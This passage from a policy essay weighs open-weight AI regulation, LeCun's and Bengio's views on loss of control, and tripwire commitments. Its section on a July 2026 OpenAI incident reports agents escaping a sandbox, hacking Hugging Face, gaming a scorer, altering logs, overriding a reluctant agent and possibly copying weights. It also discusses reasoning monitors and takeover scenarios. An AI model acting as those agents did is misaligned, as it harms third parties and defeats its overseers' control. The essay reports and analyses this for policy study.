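The comparison with drugs and cars also supports some rules for developers. Drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it. Traffic law applies to drivers, but other laws require carmakers to meet safety standards and recall faulty cars. No developer can recall published weights. LeCun's distinction between products and research is also hard to apply to open models, because a developer publishes weights much as a scientist publishes a paper, but whoever downloads them has a working product.

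Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also proves less than their title suggests. They show that a model often lacks the context to refuse harmful requests. But a rule about publication relies on somebody measuring what the model can do, not on the model's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside testers to do such measurement, for example by finding out whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, from gathering information about the victim to hiding the traces, so that defenders have an early warning. A government could use the same results to decide whether a developer should delay publication.

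*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures work best when applied to the model and others when applied where people use it, so it is unhelpful to rule out either.

### What a rule on use needs in order to work

A rule on use can prevent harm if it meets four conditions. The authorities know who the user is, a law covers what the user is doing, and an inspector can check on it, ideally before anyone gets hurt. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter a user who weighs it against the gain:

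chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The table shows how these conditions apply to a hospital that uses an open model to read scans, a criminal who runs one on private computers, and a developer testing a strong model before release.

| Condition | Hospital | Criminal | Developer before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known user | Yes | Rarely, until investigators trace an attack | Yes |
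| Regulated purpose | Yes, medicine and patient privacy | Yes, fraud and hacking are crimes | Usually not, because testing is research |
| Authority that can inspect | Yes | Not before the attack | Only if a law lets inspectors into the company |
| Penalty that deters | Usually | Often not | Only partly, because the harm could exceed what the company can pay |

The hospital meets all four conditions. It has an address, a licence and staff who could lose their jobs. Suppose it could save £200,000 by not checking a model's accuracy, inspectors catch one such hospital in four, and the fine is £2 million. The expected fine is £500,000, so the hospital does better by obeying.

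Open weights can even make inspection easier, whether the model is weak or strong. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, recommends open weights for work where a regulator or court will need an audit trail. A hospital that keeps its own copy of a model can show an inspector which version it used, whereas the provider of a closed model may change it without notice.

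However, a hospital can answer only for faults it can find. If a model has a rare defect, a thousand hospitals would each have to find it, when the developer could have found it once for all of them. Rules for hospitals therefore work better if the developer is also required to test the model, and both requirements can apply to an open model.

### A criminal with a private copy

What a criminal wants to do with a model is already illegal, so the difficulty is deterring the crime and finding a user whose requests no company sees. Suppose a fraud would bring in £100,000 and the police catch 1 per cent of such fraudsters. To deter them, the penalty would have to be as bad for the criminal as losing £10 million. Members of a doomsday cult who want to start an epidemic might not care about any penalty.

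Police cannot inspect every kitchen knife, and societies accept such limits for ordinary crime because a person with a knife can hurt only a few people before somebody stops them. These limits matter more as models improve, because a strong model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and punishing that person afterward does not undo it. A law against misuse is therefore adequate for a private user only if the model is too weak to help cause a catastrophe or if something else would prevent one.

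Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences that don't rely on finding the criminal. This is the best version of the argument for rules on use. For example, a law can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Rules are easier to enforce against a seller than against a criminal, because the seller has a known address, does regulated business, keeps records and fears losing its licence. Such defences work less well against hacking, because a hacker may not need to buy anything from a supplier who could check.

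Their 2024 essay also proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They think detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than getting a model to refuse, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from the same account. Monitoring would help with the largest open models, which most people have to rent. A criminal could avoid it by running a smaller model at home, or by renting bare servers and installing the weights without telling the owner what the servers are for.

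Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society". They think AI developers have a moral duty to bear some of it, because developers profit from good uses of AI, but they know of no legal tool that would make developers do so. Mishcon de Reya likewise finds no precedent on whether a company would be negligent if an open model it had released enabled a large attack.

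### American companies and foreign developers

Amodei made a similar argument about criminals when he opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, which some American officials were reportedly considering in July 2026. In the reply published by Anthropic, he wrote that the ban would do nothing about misuse "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and that it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

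Mishcon de Reya makes the same complaint about the safeguards in closed models, which regularly block requests even from specialists a company has hired to attack its own systems and find flaws. The firm prefers tiered access, in which professionals get more capable tools and have to account for how they use them.

Advocates of openness can fairly reply to Amodei that a testing law would not reach foreign developers any more than a ban on use reaches criminals. The American government could stop hosting companies in the United States from offering an untested model from Moonshot, for example, but it could not stop a criminal from downloading the file from a server abroad. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the "global default" for open weights and proposes a safe harbour that would protect American ones from some legal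 risks.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that China's government would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too. Mishcon de Reya considers controls on computing power the only realistic option, because chips are scarce and traceable while anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

The reply about foreign developers shows that model-level rules have gaps, but it does not close the gap in rules on use. Neither kind of rule stops a criminal who privately runs a model that a foreign company has published. But model-level rules require a government to find far fewer parties, because very few companies can train a model near the frontier, while anyone with suitable hardware can run a published one. An agreement between a few governments could therefore cover most frontier developers, but no agreement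 could cover everyone who downloads a model.

### A developer testing a model

A developer testing a strong model is easy to find, but rules on use usually don't apply until somebody sells a product or uses it for a regulated purpose. LeCun would leave testing unregulated. Yet testing can harm outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Laws against hacking fit such cases poorly because they generally punish people who intend to break in, and the developer may have intended only to run a test.

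Liability for damage would give developers a reason to be careful, but a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth £10 billion could cause an accident that does £100 billion of damage, and £40 million of extra precautions would reduce the chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, the precautions would save society £100 million on average. They would save the company only £10 million, so it would do better financially to skip them.

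A legislature could regulate the testing of strong models as a use, as it regulates laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, but the rule would apply because of what the model can do, so it would in effect be a model-level rule. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposed policies fail to deal with the realities of creating powerful AI safely. In September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the US Senate for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

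The case for regulating only uses therefore holds for the hospital, however capable the model is. For the criminal, it holds only if models are weak or defences elsewhere are strong. For the developer, it holds only if models under test are too weak to do damage.

### How the laws treat open weights

Legislators have mostly moved towards rules on models, but few of them have written separate rules for open weights.

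| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Lighter duties for open-source models, except those with systemic risk |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No exemption, and responsibility for most modified versions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The same transparency duties as for closed models |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Publishing weights can trigger a new public report (July text) |
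| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release, with no separate rule for open weights in published comparisons |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline and discussion draft | Tests before deployment, with no separate rule for open weights in the sponsors' announcement |

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on them. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from these duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders.

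The EU has thus written a version of the critics' argument into law, by regulating open models more lightly only while they are below a certain level. The law uses computing power as a stand-in for danger, although a small model trained on the right material could be more dangerous than a large one. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, but would be difficult to enforce against a developer with no European business.

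After the veto of SB 1047, California took a different approach, part of what Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a shift in state bills from liability to transparency. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model. It avoids open-source developers' main objection because it doesn't make them responsible for everything strangers do with modified copies, but it gives California no power to stop a dangerous release.

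SB 53 covers some, but not all, harm that occurs before a model is released. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, for an event to count as a critical safety incident, while an earlier federal draft did not. An AI system that escaped without causing such harm might therefore fall outside parts of California's definition, though the state laws do include models that deceive their developers to evade controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after its own models had escaped.

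### The federal bills

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, announced the first of the federal bills on 23 July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, federal rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models would have overridden new state laws under the bill's original version, while states kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. Ball proposed a similar division in his own draft statute, partly because he thinks differing state rules for developers are especially hard on startups and open-source communities.

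The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can count as a substantial modification. A company that first sold access to a closed model and later published its weights might therefore have to publish a new report, including its assessment of catastrophic risk. But the report would be due before or at the same time as the release, so the company could publish both at once, before anyone outside had read the report.

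The text also changes how a developer can argue about marginal risk. A model's help with a weapon does not count as a catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model such as Kimi K3. A developer could therefore point to a textbook, but not to another company's open model. This deals with the problem Bengio and colleagues identified, that each release looks harmless compared with the one before it.

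For the largest companies, licensed outside organisations would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the test B > R, but it applies to the whole model, not just to the effect of opening it. Suppose a closed model brings 1,000 units of benefit and 50 of risk, and publishing its weights would add 100 units of benefit and 300 of risk. The open model would still pass, with 1,100 units of benefit against 350 of risk, even though publishing the weights would leave the public 200 units worse off.

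Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

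The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. For an open model, that approval would be the regulator's last point of control. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

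The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the developer in the third column of the table of test cases. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government could also use emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These powers could stop a developer from publishing weights but could not recall weights already published.

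The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. For open models, this revives the dispute over SB 1047. If somebody fine-tunes a model and the altered version attacks a company, a court would have to decide whether it was still the original developer's model. Most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, almost six times the 93 days by which open models trailed closed ones in early December.

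Any licensing system for publishing weights may also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under American law, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. If courts decide that weights are speech, the government may find it harder to justify stopping a developer from publishing a model than from selling access to it.

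## Whether the case for openness answers loss of control

Laws against misuse work by threatening people with punishment, and most arguments for openness are also about what people do to one another with AI. Loss of control is a different danger, because the harm comes from the AI system itself.

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter, including Microsoft, hardly discuss this danger. They write about misuse, competition and security, and come closest to loss of control when they say that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter is dated 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, then formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. Such tools may help victims of attacks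 by AI agents, but they do not prevent agents from starting those attacks.

LeCun does address loss of control, and he thinks the fear of it rests on a mistake about intelligence.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In his 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun called it a fallacy that an intelligent system must want to take control. He said many very clever people have no wish to be anyone's boss. He argued that some people want to dominate others because humans evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Orangutans, which are clever but not social, have no such drive because it would be useless to them. By the same reasoning, AI systems did not evolve in groups, so they would want to dominate only if somebody built that wish into them. LeCun said doing so would be stupid and nobody would buy the result.

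The interviewer objected that humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. LeCun answered that AI systems, "as smart as they might be", will be subservient because "We set their goals". He has also compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than the politician but still take orders.

This argument does not depend on models staying weak, because it is about systems that may be smarter than people. LeCun is right that intelligence differs from a desire for power. But his conclusion assumes that a system without that desire will never seek power for another reason, and that people actually set its goals.

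Bengio disputes both points. Even without an inherited drive to dominate anyone, a system with a harmless goal may pursue dangerous subgoals because they help it reach that goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a website running at all times. If an engineer plans to switch off the server the agent runs on, the agent will do better at its task by preventing this. More money, computing power and access to other machines would also help it, as they would with almost any task.

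Bengio also points out that engineers design how such a system learns rather than designing its behaviour directly, and what it learns is so complex that they may not notice an unwanted goal. For example, the people who trained the agent that kept going to the coin's old position thought they had set its goal.

Another of LeCun's arguments does depend on weak models. According to 박, he told his Seoul audience in October 2026 that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He added that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman system will not suddenly appear and take over. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

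Gradual progress lets people learn from small failures, provided they act on them. The comparison with jets supports LeCun less, because aviation authorities examine an aircraft's design before it carries passengers and can ground the whole fleet if they later find a fault, whereas nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are published.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun accepts that developers cannot guarantee how a language model will behave. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarised his views, his reason is that the training data covers only a tiny part of the prompts people might type. He blames the design of language models for this and proposes what he calls objective-driven AI.

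Such a system would use a world model to predict the results of possible plans. It would then compare the predictions with an objective, which measures how well each plan does the task, and with guardrails, which exclude plans that would cause harm. In simplified form, the rule for choosing is:

choose the plan that does the task best, among plans whose predicted harm is below a fixed limit

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine along a busy corridor, and its guardrail excludes any plan with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of injuring someone.

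| Plan | Time needed | Predicted chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight through the crowd | 2 minutes | 1% |
| Keep close to the wall | 3 minutes | 0.01% |
| Wait until the corridor is empty | 10 minutes | 0% |

The robot rejects the first plan and takes the second, the fastest one left. A language model's refusal of dangerous requests is only a tendency learned from examples, whereas this robot would check every action against a limit that an unusual request would not change.

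However, the check works only if the prediction is accurate. If the training data for the robot's world model included no wheelchairs, the model may badly underestimate the danger of the first plan. The guardrail also covers only the harm that somebody thought to measure. Bengio considers this a general problem with giving an AI a goal and a set of safety rules, because nobody can specify everything that is unacceptable. This causes no trouble when the goal is easy to reach within the rules, but when it is hard, a capable system will search for plans that satisfy the wording of the rules and defeat their purpose, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to pay less tax.

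LeCun's proposal is also at an early stage. V-JEPA 2, a world model from his time at Meta, has planned simple movements for robot arms. The researchers trained the planning version on less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the summary in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Arms in two laboratories then picked up and placed objects, although the system had no training data from those robots. This is evidence that a machine can plan with a world model, but it is little evidence about whether guardrails would hold in a system capable of looking for ways around them.

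Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry. LeCun has indicated that it may not have a product for about five years, according to FutureSearch. The open models that governments are arguing about in 2026 are language models, whose behaviour he says nobody can guarantee. His main reassurance about these models is that they are not smart enough to take over, which again assumes that the models are weak.

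### What owners can do with an open system

Even if LeCun's design works, publishing such a system would let everyone who downloads it change its guardrails. The owner of the delivery robot could raise the limit from 0.1 to 2 per cent, and the robot would drive straight through the crowd. This might be easier than removing a language model's refusals, because changing one number requires no further training.

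LeCun's reply extends the defence argument to AIs that behave badly, whether or not anyone intended them to. It assumes that the well-behaved systems are stronger where it matters and will stay well behaved.

Bengio doubts the second assumption in particular. An AI can behave badly even when its owner means well, because harmful subgoals can arise from harmless instructions. Many AIs might therefore behave badly even if good people far outnumber bad ones.

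An uncontrolled AI could also be more reckless than a human enemy. Bengio thinks armies have rarely used biological weapons mainly because a disease might spread back to their own side. An AI trying to eliminate humanity would not have this reason to hold back.

Bengio thinks the simplest way for an AI to acquire a dangerous goal is for a person to give it one, and a few people would welcome rule by machines. Openness lets more people give a model such a goal. If a million people run an open model and one in 100,000 of them wants to free it from human control, ten people will try. The developer of a closed model could at least look for such attempts and suspend the accounts.

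An open model could also start operating independently more easily than a closed one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who now leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. An agent running on an open model could download its weights, while one running on a closed model would first have to copy them out of the company. It would still need to pay for servers, which are expensive for the largest models, so Ball's scenario assumes agents that can earn a good deal without anyone cutting off their money.

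### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of what followed to a research model the company never intended to release. AI agents running on this model escaped the test environment, coordinated without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also gained full administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

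Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with the help of AI and informed law enforcement. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

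OpenAI later gave three researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to information about the incident, and they published a 91-page report after six days of work. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, their most surprising finding was that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them deceive the test's automatic scorer. The agents had already worked out how to obtain the test answers, which the first accounts suggested they were after. They expected the scorer to check whether they had found the answers honestly, but it did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

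The test included tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. This fits the pattern Bengio described in 2024, in which a system looks for ways around the rules only when its goal is hard to reach.

Some agents declined to take part. One agent reasoned that it should not harm an outside company and paused, but went ahead after another agent told it to. METR and Redwood found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to hacking, cheating or similar behaviour, but none of these agents did so.

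None of this required a wish to rule over people, so the incident is strong evidence against LeCun's inference that an AI without such a wish will remain subservient. It is weaker evidence for an AI takeover, because the agents were pursuing a test score, often got in one another's way, and did limited damage.

### Bad design or loss of control

LeCun told Forlini that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The record largely supports his claim that the incidents were preventable. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

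Two employees had also warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report that Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically separate critical systems from the internet.

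LeCun's other claim, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", is much harder to defend. OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking exercises inside the test environment, and describes what they did as misaligned with those tasks. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their instructions. Platformer reports that agents also repeatedly tried to alter the records of their actions, mostly without success. If LeCun's claim means that training rewarded high scores and the agents pursued them, then "what they've been asked to do" includes things that nobody at OpenAI wanted, which is the problem Bengio describes.

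Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reached the opposite conclusion to LeCun. He asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, went further, writing that the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, frontier agents will be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. Her percentage is a personal judgment, and nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover, but it is based on unusually close study of the evidence, including signs of cooperation and concealment that OpenAI had not planned for.

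The two readings are compatible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that companies can be responsible for what their models do even if they don't fully control them. A better-sealed environment would probably have stopped this attack, but the agents would still have been inclined to cheat. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to repair the gaps, but it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

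Anthropic had this problem too. It reviewed its own systems after the attack and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that no company has a robust solution.

If LeCun is right that bad engineering caused the attack, that is a problem for open release, because safety then depends on the competence of whoever runs the model, and openness lets many more people run it. Suppose each operator has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an agent escape and do damage. Five companies would together have one escape every 20 years on average, while a thousand operators would have ten a year. The comparison exaggerates the danger from ordinary users, who do not order their models to practise hacking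 with the safeguards reduced. But most of them also know far less than OpenAI about containing AI.

### What keeping the models closed achieved

All the models in the Hugging Face incident were closed when it happened. Mishcon de Reya stresses that closed weights did not prevent the attack and that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. Closure is unlikely to help during pre-release testing, because a company that plans to publish its weights also tests the model privately first. The same accident could therefore happen at Moonshot the week before a release.

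The incident therefore doesn't provide the evidence Tse and colleagues asked for before they would count loss of control among the risks that open release amplifies, but it does show which safeguards worked and where they were.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into surrounding systems during the same test. Running the model with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses could make these break-ins more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also concluded that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Neither safeguard is part of the weights, so a published copy would lack both unless its owner added something similar.

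| Safeguard | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Training against cheating and escape | Only the developer can change it | Any owner can undo it |
| Instructions and software around the model | The developer chooses them | Each owner chooses them |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | The developer can apply it to every run | Each owner decides whether to monitor |
| Stopping the model | The developer can stop every copy, unless someone has stolen one | Owners can stop only the copies they run |

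Keeping the model closed mattered most after OpenAI discovered what was happening. The company isolated the research model's weights and delayed further training. If the model had already been public, OpenAI could have studied the fault and warned people, but the copies would have stayed in use. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

A closed model also stays closed only while its developer can contain it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, pointed out that the access the agents gained inside OpenAI might have let them copy their own weights out of the company. Platformer quotes him as saying that they probably did not, but that public evidence does not rule it out. Like an open release, such an escape would create a copy that nobody could recall, but it would happen without the tests that a careful developer runs before publication.

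### Studying open models

Outsiders know so much about the incident largely because OpenAI chose to disclose the attack. No law required it to, according to Booth, and Hugging Face had not been able to identify the attacker. This supports the signatories' complaint that closed models can fail without outsiders being able to see it.

Anyone with enough computing power can examine an open model, change it and test whether a proposed remedy works, and other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same weights. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents acting as researchers reduced ten measurable failures, including deception, in small open models.

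This result is encouraging but offers limited support for publishing the strongest models. The experiment used small models, which are already available and do not pose the disputed danger. It also took place at a company that could have used its own closed models. To count as progress against loss of control, the remedies have to work in much larger models and against failures nobody has yet learned to measure. The July agents, for example, cooperated in ways their developer had not anticipated, so nobody had prepared a test for that cooperation.

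Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in strong models, and researchers would then need access to those models to study it. METR and Redwood got information about one such model without OpenAI publishing its weights, and their report corrected the public account of the agents' motives. But they had only six days, and their investigation did not cover what the agents did later inside OpenAI's network. They also used one of OpenAI's models to analyse thousands of pages of records and could not rule out that it had misled them. With open weights, researchers would not have needed OpenAI's permission or had to accept its limits.

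The argument from research therefore holds only if outsiders will discover more than they could under arrangements like this one, and if the people running dangerous models will apply what they discover. The second condition is harder to meet with open models, because their owners can ignore an improvement or train it away.

### The closed lead as warning time

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander worries about a takeover by superintelligent AI but is neutral about open models. His first point is that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open models would not be undermining a solution that the big companies already have. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

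Alexander then supposes that the companies do solve alignment. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give aligned closed AIs that long to warn people about dangerous open models, prepare defences and plan a strategy. He expects the balance between attack and defence to favour the aligned side even after that. He also finds it reassuring that people who download an open model can use it but cannot improve it as a frontier company could.

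He argues that open models are not the main source of the danger of a takeover, whether or not AI can be aligned. If nobody can align AI, the danger probably arrives first in a closed model, and a ban on open ones would not prevent it. If the companies can align AI, they have a head start.

The July incident suggests a third possibility, in which a closed model is safe enough to use only because of the monitoring and software around it. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction came from such measures. A company might then appear to have the problem under control, while an open model with the same abilities and inclinations would run without those measures. The closed model's advice on how to prepare would also be doubtful, since its good conduct would depend on supervision.

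The head start may be shorter than the six months Alexander assumes, because Raschka's figure for December was 93 days. It also helps only if people use it. OpenAI had a direct interest in acting on the signs its team saw in late May, but it took almost eight weeks to begin shutting the agents down. That is more than half of 93 days, and a government would also have to persuade other companies and countries. Agreeing in advance which signs of independent action should delay an open release could save some of that time.

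Alexander does not think the public can safely wait for a visible warning of a takeover. He expects people to react strongly after a first serious attack by criminals using open models, so he would leave that danger to ordinary politics. But a superintelligent AI that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, and the research needed to prepare for it could take years. The warning he hopes for would therefore have to come from closed AI systems that people have good reason to trust, and he says nobody yet knows how to build those.

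## If-then commitments as common ground

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree in advance on what to do if it does. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

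### Tripwire, test, safeguard and delay

The "if" part is a tripwire capability, an ability that triggers stricter safeguards once a model has it. Karnofsky's main example is the ability to coach an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur would have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. A model might cross the tripwire if it gave this person more than a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack.

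The ideal test would give such people the model and see whether they succeeded, but nobody can do that safely. Testers could instead ask amateurs to work with a harmless germ that presents similar difficulties. They could also have a human expert stand in for a future model and advise amateurs by text message, to learn which steps advice helps with. Most tests are much cheaper and only ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score is weak evidence that a model is near it.

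In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls the hardest tests anyone could realistically run "limit evals". If a model did well on one, he would act as though it might well have the dangerous ability, because no practical test could show for certain whether it does.

The "then" part of his example requires two safeguards. Determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even store it, until it can. Because tests are imprecise, the developer should act when a model gets close to the tripwire, leaving a margin called a buffer.

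Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for abilities that call for hard-to-prepare safeguards and that could plausibly cause more than $100 billion of damage, or would be quite likely to cause more than $10 billion. Fraud may not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first cases and limit the losses.

### Why a sceptic can agree

Karnofsky presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who think dangerous abilities could appear very soon and people who think they may never appear. The first group expects the commitments to bring important safeguards soon, while the second expects them to require little more than testing.

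Suppose that testing a model costs £2 million and that holding it back would cost £500 million. A sceptic who sees a 1 per cent chance that the model will cross the tripwire expects to pay £7 million:

£2 million + 0.01 × £500 million = £7 million

Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance expects to pay £302 million, but considers the money well spent because the model would be dangerous. People with different estimates can support the same rule without settling who is right.

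However, the sceptic's expected cost stays low only if the tests rarely stop harmless models. If the sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an overcautious test will hold the model back, that cost rises to £102 million. People who have set aside their disagreement about timing may then argue about how strict the test should be.

### Open models and "precautionary friction"

Karnofsky was cautious about applying his proposal to open models and did not take a position on whether any particular commitment made sense for them. Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, so an open model cannot meet his first safeguard with current methods. He therefore saw "a case for" a rule against publishing the weights of a model that crosses the tripwire. But he thought open models had especially large benefits, so some dangers might justify better security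 for closed models without justifying the loss of open ones. He hoped people would stop arguing about whether open models are good or bad and ask which tripwires to set and how to test for them.

A group of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society had recently reached a similar position. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, brought them together in Bellagio, Italy, in April 2024. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) sets out seven points on which they agreed. They considered open models a positive and lasting part of AI, and knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had published one it clearly should have kept closed. They also agreed that some models, especially future ones, could be risky enough to justify a more restrictive release.

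For such models they recommended "precautionary friction", which means slowing a release while people learn more about the risks. A developer can do this through staged release, giving a small group access first and widening it gradually. It can also use structured access, which gives outsiders only as much access as they need for a particular purpose, such as safety research.

The group agreed that the dispute should be about where to draw lines but did not draw any. Bateman and colleagues listed 17 unresolved questions, including how well companies' risk thresholds work and what form they should take.

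### A worked example

Suppose a government adopts a test of how well a model can coach an amateur through a safe laboratory task as hard as making a weapon. On a scale from 0 to 100, the government sets the tripwire at 50 and starts the buffer at 35. A developer tests three models.

| Model | Score before release | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Publishes the weights |
| B | 40 | Releases the model in stages |
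| C | 60 | Withholds the weights |

The developer might first offer Model B through its own monitored service, then share the weights with approved researchers, and publish them only if nobody finds a way to raise the score close to 50. It could still sell access to Model C if it could reliably stop users from getting dangerous help and protect the weights from theft.

Two years later, programmers have built better tools for searching scientific papers and checking plans. With these tools, Model A scores 45. A new model with that score would have to go through a staged release, but nobody can recall Model A.

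Someone could also fine-tune Model A on laboratory manuals. If this added 8 points, the model would reach 53 and cross the tripwire. The developer could have measured this gain before the release by removing the model's refusals and training it on harmful material, as an attacker would, and then testing it again. Model A would then have scored 38 rather than 30, and the developer would have released it in stages. OpenAI ran this kind of worst-case test on gpt-oss in 2025 before publishing the weights.

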